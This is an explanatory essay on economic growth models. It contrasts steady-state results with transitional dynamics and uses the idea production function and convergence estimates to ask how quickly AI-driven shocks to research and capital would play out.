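# Transitional dynamics versus steady states in models of AI-driven growth

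## What are a steady state and a transition in a growth model?

An economic growth model is a small set of equations describing how an economy's output changes over years and decades. Economists wrote the first modern ones between the late 1930s and the 1950s, when they did not know whether industrial economies could grow steadily. They now use descendants of those models to forecast how artificial intelligence will affect output and technology. Many of the models have a steady state, also called a balanced growth path, in which every variable grows at a constant rate, possibly zero. The transition is the path an economy takes from its position just after a shock, such as a new technology or a jump in saving, towards its new steady state, if it has one.

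The simplest models have four ingredients. Output is everything the economy produces in a year. Capital is its stock of machines, buildings and equipment, and labour is the people who work with them. Technology, written A, is the stock of ideas that lets the same machines and people produce more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of how economists model advanced AI, starts from the usual assumption that doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone less than doubles it. A workshop with ten workers, for example, gains a lot from its first few lathes and very little from its fiftieth. As long as machines need workers, then, adding capital cannot keep output per worker growing forever unless technology also improves.

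Robert Solow's 1956 model, on which most later growth models build, takes technological progress as given. A model of how AI affects research needs a rule for how new ideas are produced.

### The idea production function

The rule that most of this literature uses is the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the yearly addition to technology. R is research input, which may mean scientists in a whole economy or people and computing power in an AI laboratory, and n is its yearly growth rate. The constant δ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, one percent more research input at a given moment raises the flow of new ideas by only half a percent, because some of the extra researchers repeat what others are doing.

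The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into technology's growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is 1, doubling technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can produce. If β is zero, past progress makes no difference to it. (Trammell and Korinek, like many others, write φ for 1−β.)

The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 in response to models such as Paul Romer's of 1990, in which β was in effect zero. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and a larger number produces permanently faster growth. But Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that the number of researchers has grown considerably while US productivity growth has been flat or falling. If λ is 1, he estimates that β is about 3 for the US economy as a whole and about 0.2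 for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, measures the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It is about 5 for chips and about a third for the US economy, so doubling all the research ever done improves the economy's technology by roughly 26 percent.

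The steady state follows in a few lines. Technology grows at a constant rate only if R^λ A^(−β) stays constant. The first factor rises by λn a year. The second falls by β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel when

growth rate of A = λn/β = rn

and at no other rate. The path is also stable as long as β is positive. If technology runs ahead of it, ideas become harder to find faster than research input can compensate, and growth slows; if technology lags behind, growth picks up. With n at zero the steady-state growth rate is zero too. Technology still improves, but ever more slowly. This is why economists call the model semi-endogenous: research inside the model produces the ideas, yet sustained growth needs research input that keeps growing, and in Jones's version that growth ultimately comes from population, which the model takes as given.

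The same equation can describe a single field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI algorithms. In that paper, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

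### Level effects, growth effects and explosions

A shock can change a steady state in two ways. A level effect permanently raises output or technology without changing the long-run growth rate, while a growth effect changes that rate.

Saving is the classic case of the first. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) explained that a country that permanently raises its saving rate ends up with higher output than it would otherwise have had, "and must therefore grow faster for a while". The faster growth ends because each extra machine bought with the additional saving adds less output than the one before, and all of them wear out. Eventually the additional saving goes entirely to maintaining the larger stock of machines.

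Research has level effects as well. Suppose research input doubles overnight and then goes back to growing at n. Long-run growth is still λn/β, but technology ends up on a path that is higher by a factor of 2^r. Better-educated researchers have a similar effect, according to Jones. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5 percent and everyone gets twenty years of it, the workforce's productivity rises by a fixed multiple and then stays at that level. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, get the same result in a model with both capital and research. Saving, research efficiency and the share of resources going to research all shift levels and shape the transition, but they don't affect long-run growth. Only a change in n, λ or β does that.

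Explosive growth is different from both, since there is no steady state to approach. It arises in the idea production function when β is below zero, so that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. Trammell and Korinek work through the case where β is −1 and research input is constant. The growth rate then doubles every time technology does. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and technology reaches infinity at the end of the second year. Anyone who puts a negative β into λn/β gets a negative growth rate, which is nonsense; the formula describes a path that does not exist. (At β of exactly zero, with research input growing, growth speeds up without limit but never reaches infinity at a finite date.)

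No real economy can produce infinite output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an earlier version of their review, suggest that an economy might resemble such a path for a time, until land, energy or another limit constrains growth. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the exponents for AI research may not stay constant, so acceleration that sustains itself today may stop doing so later. Historical evidence indicates that β is above zero, but AI could lead to an explosion in another way, by letting research input grow with technology.

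### Convergence speed and half-life

When a stable steady state exists, the length of the transition depends on the convergence speed, v, which is the share of the remaining gap that closes each year. If an economy's output is 10 percent below its steady-state path and v is 5 percent a year, it makes up about half a percentage point in the first year and less in each later year as the gap shrinks. The half-life, the time it takes to close half the gap, is 0.69 divided by v, or about 14 years. The economy is still about 6 percent below its path after 10 years, 5 percent below after 14, and 2.5 percent below after 28. Because the gap never closes completely, the half-life is more useful than an arrival date.

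All this assumes that the economy converges to its steady state, but Le Van and colleagues show that it may not. In their model, old knowledge becomes obsolete, and for some parameter values existing knowledge makes new ideas far harder to find. When knowledge rises above its balanced path, new discoveries no longer make up for obsolescence, and the stock falls below the path. Discovery then becomes easy again, and the stock rises back above it. The economy can keep cycling this way even though a balanced path exists. They present their parameter values as a theoretical stress test, not a description of any actual economy, so the result is more a reason to check for stability than to expect cycles.

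### What steady-state formulas leave out

Modellers like steady states partly because they are simple. The steady-state growth rate, λn/β, depends on only three numbers, so nobody has to measure the productivity constant δ, the starting level of technology or the share of people who do research. The sign of β is enough to tell steady growth from an explosion. Constant growth also looks realistic for the United States, where income per person has risen by around 2 percent a year for 150 years.

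But a forecast for the next ten years depends heavily on the quantities that dropped out. In *The Timescale of Economic Models: How Long Is the Long Run?* (1971), Anthony Atkinson complained that economists often knew where their models were heading but very seldom how quickly. He argued that speed is also a prediction of a model, and so another way to test it. Solow similarly regretted that growth theory, his own field, had done reasonably well at comparing equilibrium paths but had never properly dealt with departures from them. He also doubted that an economy pushed off its path would return to it, since the investment it missed in the meantime would have changed where it was going.

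Economists writing about AI have inherited the habit, sometimes openly. The 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's review sets transition dynamics aside in its introduction. In a 2025 revision, they calculate that if machines could replace labour throughout production, with land earning 5 percent of income, the steady-state growth rate would rise more than tenfold. The calculation doesn't give a date for that rise. By contrast, the most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the AI company Anthropic, has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. A finance ministry that believed such a projection could plan around it, but a steady-state formula cannot produce one.

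A long-run focus can also exaggerate small differences between models. Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, objects that it draws too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. In the idea production function, for example, if research input is constant and technology initially grows at 2 percent a year, growth stays at 2 percent forever when β is exactly zero but eventually falls toward zero when β is 0.05. Yet after fifty years, the second economy is still growing at 1.9 percent. Long transitions can also blur the distinction between level and growth effects. *Macroeconomic Policies and Growth*, a 1995 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, accepts that policies that raise investment change only the level of output in the standard model, but adds that this may matter little in practice because the transition is so long that growth over extended periods changes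 anyway.

An example shows how much the effects of a change over the next decade can differ from its long-run effects. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, roughly Jones's values for the United States, and research input grows by 3 percent a year, so technology grows by 1 percent a year. Research input then either doubles once and keeps growing at 3 percent, or doesn't jump but starts growing at 6 percent. Technology starts at 100 in both cases.

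| Change to research input | Growth of technology at the start | Technology after 10 years | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 111 | 1% |
| One-off doubling | 2% | 119 | 1% |
| Growth rate doubles to 6% | 1% | 112 | 2% |

Only the last row has a higher steady-state growth rate, so its level of technology eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. For the first decade, however, it is hard to distinguish from no change at all, and technology stays higher under the one-off doubling for about 37 years.

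AI may well cause both a sudden jump in effective research input and a lasting rise in its growth rate. A forecaster who compared these two changes by their steady states would predict long-run growth correctly but get the next ten years wrong. Extrapolating from the first year's growth would work fairly well for a while and then give badly wrong forecasts. People preparing safety measures or policy need to know which change will dominate over the years they are planning for, and that depends on how long transitions last.

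## How quickly do economies converge, in theory and in the data?

In Solow's model with ordinary parameter values, a closed economy that is short of capital makes up about 5 percent of the shortfall each year and half of it in 13 years. Economists' estimates of convergence among real countries and regions differ from that figure and from one another, ranging from well under 1 percent a year to about 13 percent.

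### The convergence speed in Solow's model

Let k be capital per unit of effective labour, which is the capital stock divided by the product of technology and the number of workers. Output per unit of effective labour is k^α, where α is capital's share of national income, about a third in most countries. People invest a constant fraction s of output, which raises k. Wear and tear lowers it, and so does growth in population or technology, because the same machines then have to serve more effective labour. If m is the sum of population growth, technology growth and depreciation, then

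dk/dt = s k^α − m k

In the steady state the two terms on the right are equal. Suppose k is 1 percent below its steady-state value. The investment needed to hold k constant, m k, is then 1 percent lower too. Output, and with it actual investment, is only α percent lower, because returns to capital diminish. Investment therefore exceeds what the economy needs to stand still by (1 − α) percent, and k gains (1 − α) × m percent a year on its steady state. The convergence speed is

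v = (1 − α) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

Output per worker approaches its steady-state path at the same speed as capital per worker. Groth (2014), in *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions*, assumes annual population growth of 1 percent, technology growth of 2 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, which add up to 8 percent. With a capital share of one third, the gap to the steady-state path closes at 5.3 percent a year and halves in 13 years. With a capital share of 0.75, it closes at 2 percent a year and halves in 35 years.

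The saving rate affects an economy's steady state but does not appear in the formula for the speed of convergence, so a country that saves more closes the same fraction of its remaining gap each year as one that saves less. The level of technology does not appear either, so rich and poor countries can converge at the same speed.

Small differences in the convergence rate v matter a great deal over a planning horizon. At 5 percent a year, an economy closes 90 percent of the gap to its steady state in 46 years. At 2 percent, that takes 115 years, and only 18 percent of the gap closes in the first ten. At 1 percent, closing half the gap takes 69 years, and less than a tenth closes in the first decade.

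The Solow model assumes a constant saving rate. Convergence can be faster if households choose how much to save, because capital earns a high return when it is scarce, which may induce them to save more. *Convergence* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1992) uses a model of this kind. With a capital share of 0.35 and otherwise standard values, the model converges at 12.6 percent a year, a half-life of 5.5 years. With a share of 0.80, the speed falls to 2.6 percent and the half-life rises to 27 years.

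### What happens as the capital share approaches one

In both versions of the model, convergence slows as the capital share rises, and its speed, v, is zero when the share is exactly one. When diminishing returns set in later, capital accumulation continues for longer and raises output further. This matters for AI because automation tends to raise the capital share by letting capital do work that only people could do before.

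The next table shows the effect of the same permanent 10 percent rise in the saving rate (for example, from 20 to 22 percent of output) at four capital shares. It uses Solow's model with m at 8 percent.

| Capital share | Convergence speed | Half-life | Extra output after 10 years | Extra output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5.3% | 13 years | 2.0% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2.0% | 35 years | 5.5% | 33% |
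| 0.9 | 0.8% | 87 years | 7.1% | 136% |
| 1 | 0 | none | 8.3% | no limit |

The last three rows differ greatly in the long run. Barro and Sala-i-Martin make this point about capital shares of 0.8 and 1.0, which look close but imply a half-life of 27 years and an infinite one. Over ten years, however, the rows are hard to tell apart. A forecaster predicting output a decade ahead would make only a small error by mistaking a capital share of 0.9 for one of 1, but a very large error by relying on the long-run column.

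### The 2 percent rule

Economists worried about slow convergence well before they had good data on it. In 1963, Ryuzo Sato calculated how long a Solow economy would take to adjust to a change in fiscal policy, and found that most of the adjustment would take about a century. The formula gives a similar figure if we assume that machines never wear out. In that case m would be 3 percent instead of 8, v would be 2 percent at the usual capital share, and 90 percent of the adjustment would take 115 years. Atkinson, who complained that economists neglected speed, wanted to see calculations like Sato's for every growth model.

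Economists could not test the prediction until they had long records of income in many places. They usually fit the relationship between starting income and later growth across a sample of economies, then calculate v from its slope. If v is 2 percent and two economies are heading for the same path, the one that starts half as rich should grow about 1.1 percentage points a year faster over the next 25 years.

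Barro and Sala-i-Martin first estimated v, the speed of convergence, for the 48 contiguous US states, which share a currency and broadly similar laws and technology, and so probably have similar steady states. For personal income between 1880 and 1988, they found a v of 1.75 percent a year. Estimates for individual decades varied much more. The estimate was −1.2 percent for the 1920s, when a collapse in farm prices hit states that were already poor, and 3.7 percent for the 1940s, when farm prices recovered. Once they allowed for the industries each state specialised in, the estimate for every period was between 1.4 and 3.6 percent, and the estimate for all periods combined was 2.5 percent. Oil prices had similarly distorted the figures for state output in the 1970s and 1980s.

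In a simple comparison of 98 countries between 1960 and 1985, poor countries grew no faster than rich ones, and the estimated convergence rate, v, was slightly negative. When Barro and Sala-i-Martin held constant school enrolment, government consumption, political instability and a measure of price distortions, as proxies for differences in the countries' long-run paths, v rose to 1.84 percent a year. For 20 rich countries, the same adjustment raised it from about 1 percent to 2 percent. Economists call this conditional convergence, meaning that each country approaches its own path, which may be a poor one. If the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had been approaching the US path at 2 percent a year, they should have grown by more than 6 percent a year over that period, but they grew by only 0.8 percent.

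Mankiw, Romer and Weil, also in 1992, estimated a similar speed of convergence with a different method, using Solow's model and controlling for investment and population growth. When they added schooling, their estimates also came close to 2 percent. Because the results for states and countries were so similar, many economists began to treat 2 percent as nearly a universal constant.

### Why convergence might be slower than the simple model predicts

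Convergence at 2 percent is much slower than either version of the model predicts with a capital share of one third. Mankiw, Romer and Weil addressed this by counting skills as a second kind of capital, which people accumulate through schooling much as firms accumulate machines. If machines and skills each earn a third of income, capital's combined share is two thirds. With m at 6 percent, the convergence rate v is then 2 percent.

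Interest rates are also evidence against a narrow view of capital, as Robert King and Sergio Rebelo argued in a 1993 paper on transitions in this family of models. If a country is poor because it lacks machines, the machines it has should earn a very high return. With a capital share of one third, an economy whose output is half its steady-state level for lack of machines has an eighth of its steady-state capital, and the return on capital is four times normal. At a tenth of steady-state output, the return is a hundred times normal. Nobody has observed returns like these in countries that grew quickly for decades, so a shortage of machines cannot have accounted for most of their growth. With a share of 0.75, the return at a tenth of steady-state output is only about twice normal, but the transition is correspondingly slow. These models can therefore produce long periods of rapid catch-up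 through machines alone only if interest rates are extremely high.

Learning can slow convergence even when capital's share is the usual one third. Groth and Wendner (2013), in *Embodied learning by investing and speed of convergence*, modeled firms that become more productive by producing and installing equipment, with the resulting know-how spreading to everyone. The stock of experience is the sum of all past investment. When all technological progress comes from outside the economy, their model converges at 8.8 percent a year. In their baseline, learning from investment accounts for 60 percent of growth in output per person, and the speed falls to 1.6 percent. If learning accounts for all of it, the speed is 0.8 percent. They adjusted progress from outside the economy in each case to keep long-run growth per person at 2 percent, so these economies share a steady-state growth rate and differ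 only in how quickly they approach it.

The slowdown has two causes. First, experience is a large stock built up over generations, and investment adds only about 3 percent to it in a typical year, so a shortfall takes a long time to make up. Second, learning weakens the force that normally ends a transition. When capital is scarce relative to output, investment is high, which ordinarily removes the scarcity. Here investment also raises productivity, and hence output, so capital stays scarce for longer. The slowdown is smaller if firms learn only from net investment, the part beyond replacing worn-out machines. The baseline convergence speed is then 2.8 percent.

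Groth and Wendner's simulations also show that a single number describes a whole transition poorly. The figure of 1.6 percent applies close to the steady state. When capital and experience both start a tenth away from their steady-state values, the ratio of output to capital closes the first half of its gap at about 4.3 percent a year, which takes 16 years. Closing 90 percent of the gap takes about 110 years, compared with 27 without learning. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first fifteen years would be far too optimistic about the rest, while using the textbook speed near the steady state would underestimate the early pace.

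### Why other estimates are much faster

All this assumes that 2 percent is a good estimate of the speed of convergence. The main objection is that comparing countries confuses slow convergence with differences in steady states. If a rich country and a poor one have both reached their steady states, they grow at the same rate, and a regression that omits the difference between those steady states will make the poor country appear to be failing to catch up. The controls that Barro and Sala-i-Martin used remove only measured differences. Unmeasured ones, such as differences in the quality of institutions, push the estimate of v towards zero.

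Islam (1995), in *Growth Empirics*, dealt with this by observing the same countries over five-year spans from 1960 to 1985. He gave each country its own fixed term to absorb lasting differences in technology or institutions. With these terms, the estimated convergence rate v rose from about 0.6 percent in a single comparison to between 4 and 5 percent for 96 countries, and from 1.5 percent to between 7 and 9 percent for 22 rich countries. The shorter spans alone made almost no difference. In the large sample, the implied capital share fell from an implausible 0.83 to 0.44, which removed most of the need for a very broad definition of capital.

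*Reopening the Convergence Debate* (Caselli, Esquivel and Lefort, 1996) added a second correction. Investment and population growth respond to economic growth as well as causing it, so treating them as independent causes distorts the estimate. The paper used changes between five-year periods in 97 countries, which eliminates fixed differences between countries, and used earlier values of each variable to predict the later ones. Its test of Solow's model gave a v of 12.8 percent, about twenty times the comparable figure from a single cross-section, and a wider set of controls gave about 10 percent. If these estimates are right, the half-life is between five and seven years, and countries spend most of their time near their steady states.

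But their own results give some reason for doubt. Their test of the Solow model gave a capital share of 0.10, far below any accounting measure. Combined with the estimated speed, that share would require populations to grow by 10 percent a year. Caselli and colleagues took this as evidence against Solow's model, which is fair, but it also makes the estimated speed hard to use in that model. Benavente and Quijada later redid the analysis with other estimators, attributed the 12 percent estimate to a problem of method, and put the true speed at 3 or 4 percent.

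Several errors can make convergence look faster than it is. If a statistical office records a country's income as 5 percent too low in one year and gets it right five years later, the country appears to have caught up by 5 percent. Methods with country terms are especially prone to such errors because they discard the large, lasting differences between countries and keep the small movements over time, a larger share of which comes from mistakes and business cycles. Short records add another bias. With five observations per country, temporary ups and downs affect the average to which income seems to return, so the return looks faster than it is. Barro and Sala-i-Martin checked their estimates for the states by relating each decade's growth to income ten years before the decade began, which avoids most temporary recording errors. They got 2.8 percent instead of 2.4, so bad data can hardly explain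 their result.

Longer data series improve estimates of convergence speed more than sophisticated estimators do. Barro (2014), in *Convergence and Modernization*, found convergence of 1.7 percent a year for countries since 1960 without country fixed effects, and considered the much higher estimate with them misleading. He found 2.6 percent for 28 countries with records starting between 1870 and 1896, a sample in which country fixed effects are more reliable. This is the most persuasive single estimate for the convergence of national income, although countries with records that old are not a random sample.

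Abreu, de Groot and Florax (2005), in *A Meta‐Analysis of β‐Convergence*, analysed about 600 published estimates. (The β in their title is the speed v, not diminishing returns to research.) They concluded that speaking of a natural rate of convergence is misleading, because different studies measure different things. Correcting for unobserved differences in technology raised the estimates. Groth judges any speed from 2 to 9 percent a year to be empirically reasonable, which implies half-lives from 35 years down to just under 8.

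Part of that range may come from mixing up capital and technology. McQuinn and Whelan point out in *Solow (1956) as a Model of Cross-Country Growth Dynamics* that Solow's theory predicts that the ratio of capital to output will converge, but predicts nothing about output per worker without an added assumption about how technology changes. Groth reports that McQuinn and Whelan found speeds similar to Islam's, between 5 and 9 percent. This is roughly what the formula gives for capital alone, which suggests that the slow part of catching up is something other than capital accumulation.

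### Has catch-up itself changed?

The speed of convergence has changed over time, at least in simple comparisons. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You (2021) found that poor countries began to gain on rich ones around 2000, after failing to do so for decades. Policies and institutions in poor countries had also moved closer to those of rich ones, and many of these had become worse predictors of growth. *Converging to Convergence*, a tutorial using their data on about 160 countries, explains that the simple comparison therefore drew closer to the one that holds institutions constant. Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina replied that the change came largely from leaving out country fixed effects. With these included, they found no major shift in convergence and no weakening of the link between institutions and growth.

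Even on the favourable reading, catch-up is slow. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, another tutorial on the same site, estimates it at 0.36 percent a year for 2000 to 2019, a half-life of 190 years. This rate measures how quickly countries approach one another, without adjusting for differences in their institutions and policies, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a country approaches its own steady state.

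### What the evidence can say about AI

None of these studies covers an economy at the technological frontier adjusting to a new technology. A poor country that is catching up can buy existing machines and copy methods that have worked elsewhere, but firms at the frontier have to find out what a new technology is good for while they are investing in it. Barro and Sala-i-Martin say that their estimates cannot separate capital accumulation from the spread of technology or the movement of workers and money between places, and Groth warns against reading cross-country results as measurements of the mechanism in Solow's model. So it would be a mistake to take 2 percent a year as the speed at which the United States would respond to AI, and it isn't clear whether that figure is too high or too low.

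The formula for capital is more useful, provided one remembers how little of the adjustment it covers. Suppose a new technology makes every worker as productive as 1.1 workers were before, and firms start using it at once. With a capital share of one third, output rises by 6.6 percent immediately, before anyone has installed an extra machine. Capital accumulation brings the gain to 8 percent after ten years and eventually to 10. Here the steady-state answer is a tolerable guide to the first decade. With a capital share of 0.75, the immediate gain is 2.4 percent and the ten-year gain 3.8 percent, although the eventual gain is still 10. (Delays in adoption and construction would come on top of this, and research has a convergence speed of its own.)

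AI could also raise or lower v itself. More automation would lower it by raising the capital share. Faster technological progress would raise it, and so would equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete sooner. If technology growth rose to 5 percent a year and depreciation to 10 percent, with population growth still at 1 percent, m would double to 16 percent. Then v would be 10.7 percent at a capital share of one third and 4 percent at a share of 0.75. Edmund Phelps argued in 1962 that economies converge faster when progress comes built into new machines, as it does with computer chips, because old machines lose their value sooner and past investment matters less. Groth and Wendner confirm this for progress that arrives from outside the economy, but find that the advantage disappears when progress comes from learning by investing.

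In theory, a region that can borrow freely should also reach its steady-state capital stock quickly, since it need not wait for its own residents to save. Output in the US states should therefore have converged much faster than income, but Barro and Sala-i-Martin found nearly the same speed for both. They suggested that people can borrow against a factory more easily than against an education, so the slow accumulation of skills slows convergence. A boom in AI investment could similarly leave behind the skills and working methods that make data centres useful to other firms, because only the data centres are good collateral.

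## How quickly does a research system settle down after a shock?

The speed at which capital converges depends on how fast growth and depreciation dilute the old stock. In the idea production function, the half-life of a disturbance is the time research input takes to double, divided by λ, regardless of how hard new ideas are to find. If λ is 1, the half-life is 17 years when research input grows by 4 percent a year and 69 years when it grows by 1 percent.

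### Where the speed comes from

Write g for the growth rate of technology. Dividing the idea production function by A gave g = δ R^λ A^(−β), and taking logarithms gives

ln g = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

Each year ln R rises by n and ln A rises by g, while δ stays where it is. So

d(ln g)/dt = λn − βg

The two terms cancel at the steady-state growth rate, λn/β, as before. To find the speed, it helps to work with 1/g, which is proportional to the time technology takes to double (the doubling time is 0.69/g). Its rate of change is −(1/g) times the rate of change of ln g, or

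d(1/g)/dt = β − λn × (1/g)

This is an ordinary linear equation. Its right side is zero when 1/g equals β/(λn), and any gap from that value shrinks in proportion to itself, at the rate λn. Hence

v = λn

The result is exact for a shock of any size, provided one measures the gap in technology's doubling time. The exponent β affects the steady-state growth rate, λn/β, but neither β nor the productivity constant δ affects the speed of convergence.

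The reason is easier to see from another form of the same equation. Multiplying dA/dt by βA^(β−1) gives

d(A^β)/dt = β δ R^λ

Because the right side contains only research input, technology raised to the power β is a running total of all research ever done, adjusted for duplication. A research system has settled down once the work done before the shock is a negligible part of that total. This happens sooner when research input grows faster. If growth is slow, the old work remains a large part of the total for generations.

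| Growth of research input | Half-life if λ = 1 | Half-life if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 139 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 69 years |
| 4% a year | 17 years | 35 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 14 years |

The first row matters most for the very long run, since in Jones's model the growth of research input eventually falls to the growth of population. At 1 percent a year, a research system disturbed in 2026 would reach the halfway point in about 2095. (By the same rule, a system whose research input doubled every year would have a half-life of one year, which is why AI laboratories may settle much sooner than national economies.)

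If the shock is a change in n, the new value determines how quickly the system settles. In the earlier example, growth in research input rose from 3 to 6 percent a year, which raised steady-state technology growth from 1 to 2 percent. The transition has a half-life of 12 years, and after ten years growth has reached only 1.3 percent. A fall in n lowers the steady-state growth rate and slows the transition to it.

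The formula v = λn assumes that ideas last forever, which is questionable. If a fraction d of technology becomes obsolete each year, the speed becomes λn + βd. With n at 4 percent, λ at 1, β at 3.1 and obsolescence of 1 percent a year, v rises from 4 to 7.1 percent and the half-life falls from 17 years to 10. Diminishing returns then affect the speed, but the long-run growth rate is still λn/β. Nobody has a good estimate of d for a whole economy's knowledge, so v = λn is better read as a lower bound on the speed in this simple model.

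### A tenfold rise in research

Now let research input jump by a factor m and then go back to growing at n. Before the jump the system was on its balanced path. Because A^β is a running total, its value relative to the path it would otherwise have followed is

m^λ − (m^λ − 1) e^(−λnt)

This starts at 1, because the jump doesn't affect earlier research, and approaches m^λ as research done after the jump comes to make up almost all of the total. Technology is this quantity raised to the power 1/β.

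For example, with λ at 1, β at 3.1 (close to Jones's value for the US economy) and n at 4 percent, technology grows by 1.3 percent a year before a tenfold jump.

| Years after the jump | Growth of technology | Technology relative to the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | same |
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% higher |
| 5 | 4.9% | 37% higher |
| 10 | 3.3% | 56% higher |
| 20 | 2.2% | 78% higher |
| 50 | 1.5% | 102% higher |
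| Long run | 1.3% | 110% higher |

In the model, ten times as much research eventually raises technology to 2.1 times its old path, and a third of that gain comes within five years. Steady-state growth is 1.3 percent both before and after, so comparing those rates would show no effect. After a decade, technology is 56 percent above its old path, whereas extending the initial growth rate of 12.9 percent for the whole decade would put it at more than three times that path.

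No economy could expand research tenfold overnight. If the same expansion took ten years, research input would grow by about 27 percent a year (as a continuous rate) during that decade, then return to 4 percent. Technology growth would peak at 6.3 percent at the end of the decade. Technology would then be 26 percent above the old path, compared with 56 percent if the expansion had happened overnight. After twenty years it would be 64 percent above, compared with 78 percent. The slower build-up would not change the eventual gain or the steady state.

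The example also shows what it means for β to affect only the destination. Jones's β for computer chips is about 0.2. With the same jump and the same n, technology in such a field would end up 100,000 times above its old path, and after five years it would already be about 126 times above it. Measured in doublings, though, both fields have made 42 percent of their eventual gain after five years. The economy has managed about half of a doubling and the chip field seven doublings. (The 100,000 should not be taken literally, as it is hard to believe that β would stay put over so wide a range.)

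### Large shocks and small ones

The 17-year half-life is for the doubling time of technology, which fell from 54 years to 5.4 and had recovered to about 30 after 17 years. The table shows shorter half-lives for growth and the level of technology. Growth jumped by 11.6 percentage points, and half of that increase had gone in under two and a half years. Technology eventually gained an extra 110 percent, and had half of that gain after just under ten years.

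These measures all agree for a tiny shock, but for a large one they differ in a way that depends on the shock's direction. If research input doubles, half of the extra growth disappears in 10 years. If it halves, growth drops from 1.3 percent to 0.65 percent and takes 27 years to regain half of the loss. The recovery is slow because the smaller research effort adds less to the running total, so old work dominates that total for longer. A single convergence speed therefore overstates how long a research boom affects the growth rate and understates how long a slump does.

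Papageorgiou and Perez-Sebastian (2007), in *Is the Asymptotic Speed of Convergence a Good Proxy for the Transitional Growth Path?*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing two models of research-driven growth, one of which also lets people choose how much education to acquire. Economists often judge such models by their speed near the steady state, partly because it is easy to calculate. The paper found that this can mislead, and that telling the models apart requires following the whole path of an economy that starts far from its steady state. A working-paper version, *Is the Speed of Convergence a Good Proxy for the Transitional Growth Path?*, adds that including education makes the predicted speed much less sensitive to the initial shock. If so, the large differences between shocks in the simple equation may arise partly because it omits education.

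Data on national incomes are another reason not to rely on the exact shape of these curves. In the idea production function, a system whose technology lags behind its path closes the gap fastest at the beginning. *Is the Speed of Convergence Constant?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds the reverse for countries. Poor economies grow faster than rich ones, other things equal, but by less than their extra distance from the steady state would imply, so convergence speeds up as they get closer. Like other cross-country evidence, this is a weak test of how research behaves at the frontier, but it does suggest that the early part of a transition depends in practice on more than one equation can capture.

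### Twenty years of extra research

The idea production function treats research as a single activity, but in practice some firms innovate by improving their own products, while others displace a competitor's product or create a new one. In *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy*, Atkeson and Burstein (2019) built a model that includes several standard accounts of this process as special cases. They used it to study how much productivity and output would respond if policy led firms to invest more in innovation.

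In these models, two quantities largely determine how quickly a research system settles down after a shock. The first is how much productivity growth immediately rises when innovative investment rises by one percent. The second is the strength of knowledge spillovers over time, meaning how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones. Atkeson, Burstein and Chatzikonstantinou (2019), in *Transitional Dynamics in Aggregate Models of Innovative Investment*, use the same two quantities to describe the short, medium and long run, and the effects on welfare, across this family of models.

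In the idea production function, an increase in research immediately raises growth by the proportional increase times λ times the current growth rate. If technology is growing by 1.3 percent a year and λ is 1, ten percent more research adds 0.13 percentage points to growth. β governs the spillover and so determines how quickly that addition fades.

In Atkeson and Burstein's calculations, a permanent ten percent increase in research staff raises productivity by between 1.6 and 5.2 percent over twenty years, depending on the version of the model. Output rises less, by between 0.3 and 4.2 percent, presumably because the extra researchers have to come out of production. These effects are much smaller than those on the balanced growth path, and Atkeson and Burstein conclude that the scope for raising productivity this way is modest.

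The simple formula gives a similar figure. With the parameter values of the tenfold example, ten percent more research raises technology by 1.7 percent after twenty years and by 3.1 percent in the long run. If β were zero, with growth still starting at 1.3 percent, the gain would be 2.6 percent after twenty years and would keep increasing forever. Changing β from one value to the other therefore changes productivity after twenty years by only 0.9 percent. The top of Atkeson and Burstein's range is above both twenty-year figures, so reaching it requires either a larger immediate effect than the simple equation allows at these values or discoveries that make later ones easier. For forecasting technology over two decades, a precise measurement of the immediate effect is more useful than the exact value of β.

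These numbers are based on a given increase in research staff, but a subsidy may produce a smaller increase than its designers intend. If scientists are scarce, some of the money will go to higher salaries.

### When people choose how much research to do

The calculations so far fix the path of research input in advance, but in a fuller model it responds to the shock. Steger (2002), in *Transitional Dynamics in R&D-based Models of Endogenous Growth*, studied an economy with two stocks that change slowly, capital and technology. Households choose how much to consume, and workers move between research and production according to what each pays.

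Steger's baseline has population growing by 1.5 percent a year and a λ of 0.5. If the share of people in research never changed, v = λn would give a speed of 0.75 percent a year and a half-life of 92 years. He reports half-lives for income per person of 102 years if a benevolent planner runs the economy and 137 years if markets do. Convergence is slower under markets because producers with patents have some monopoly power, which lowers the interest rate and therefore the reward for accumulating capital.

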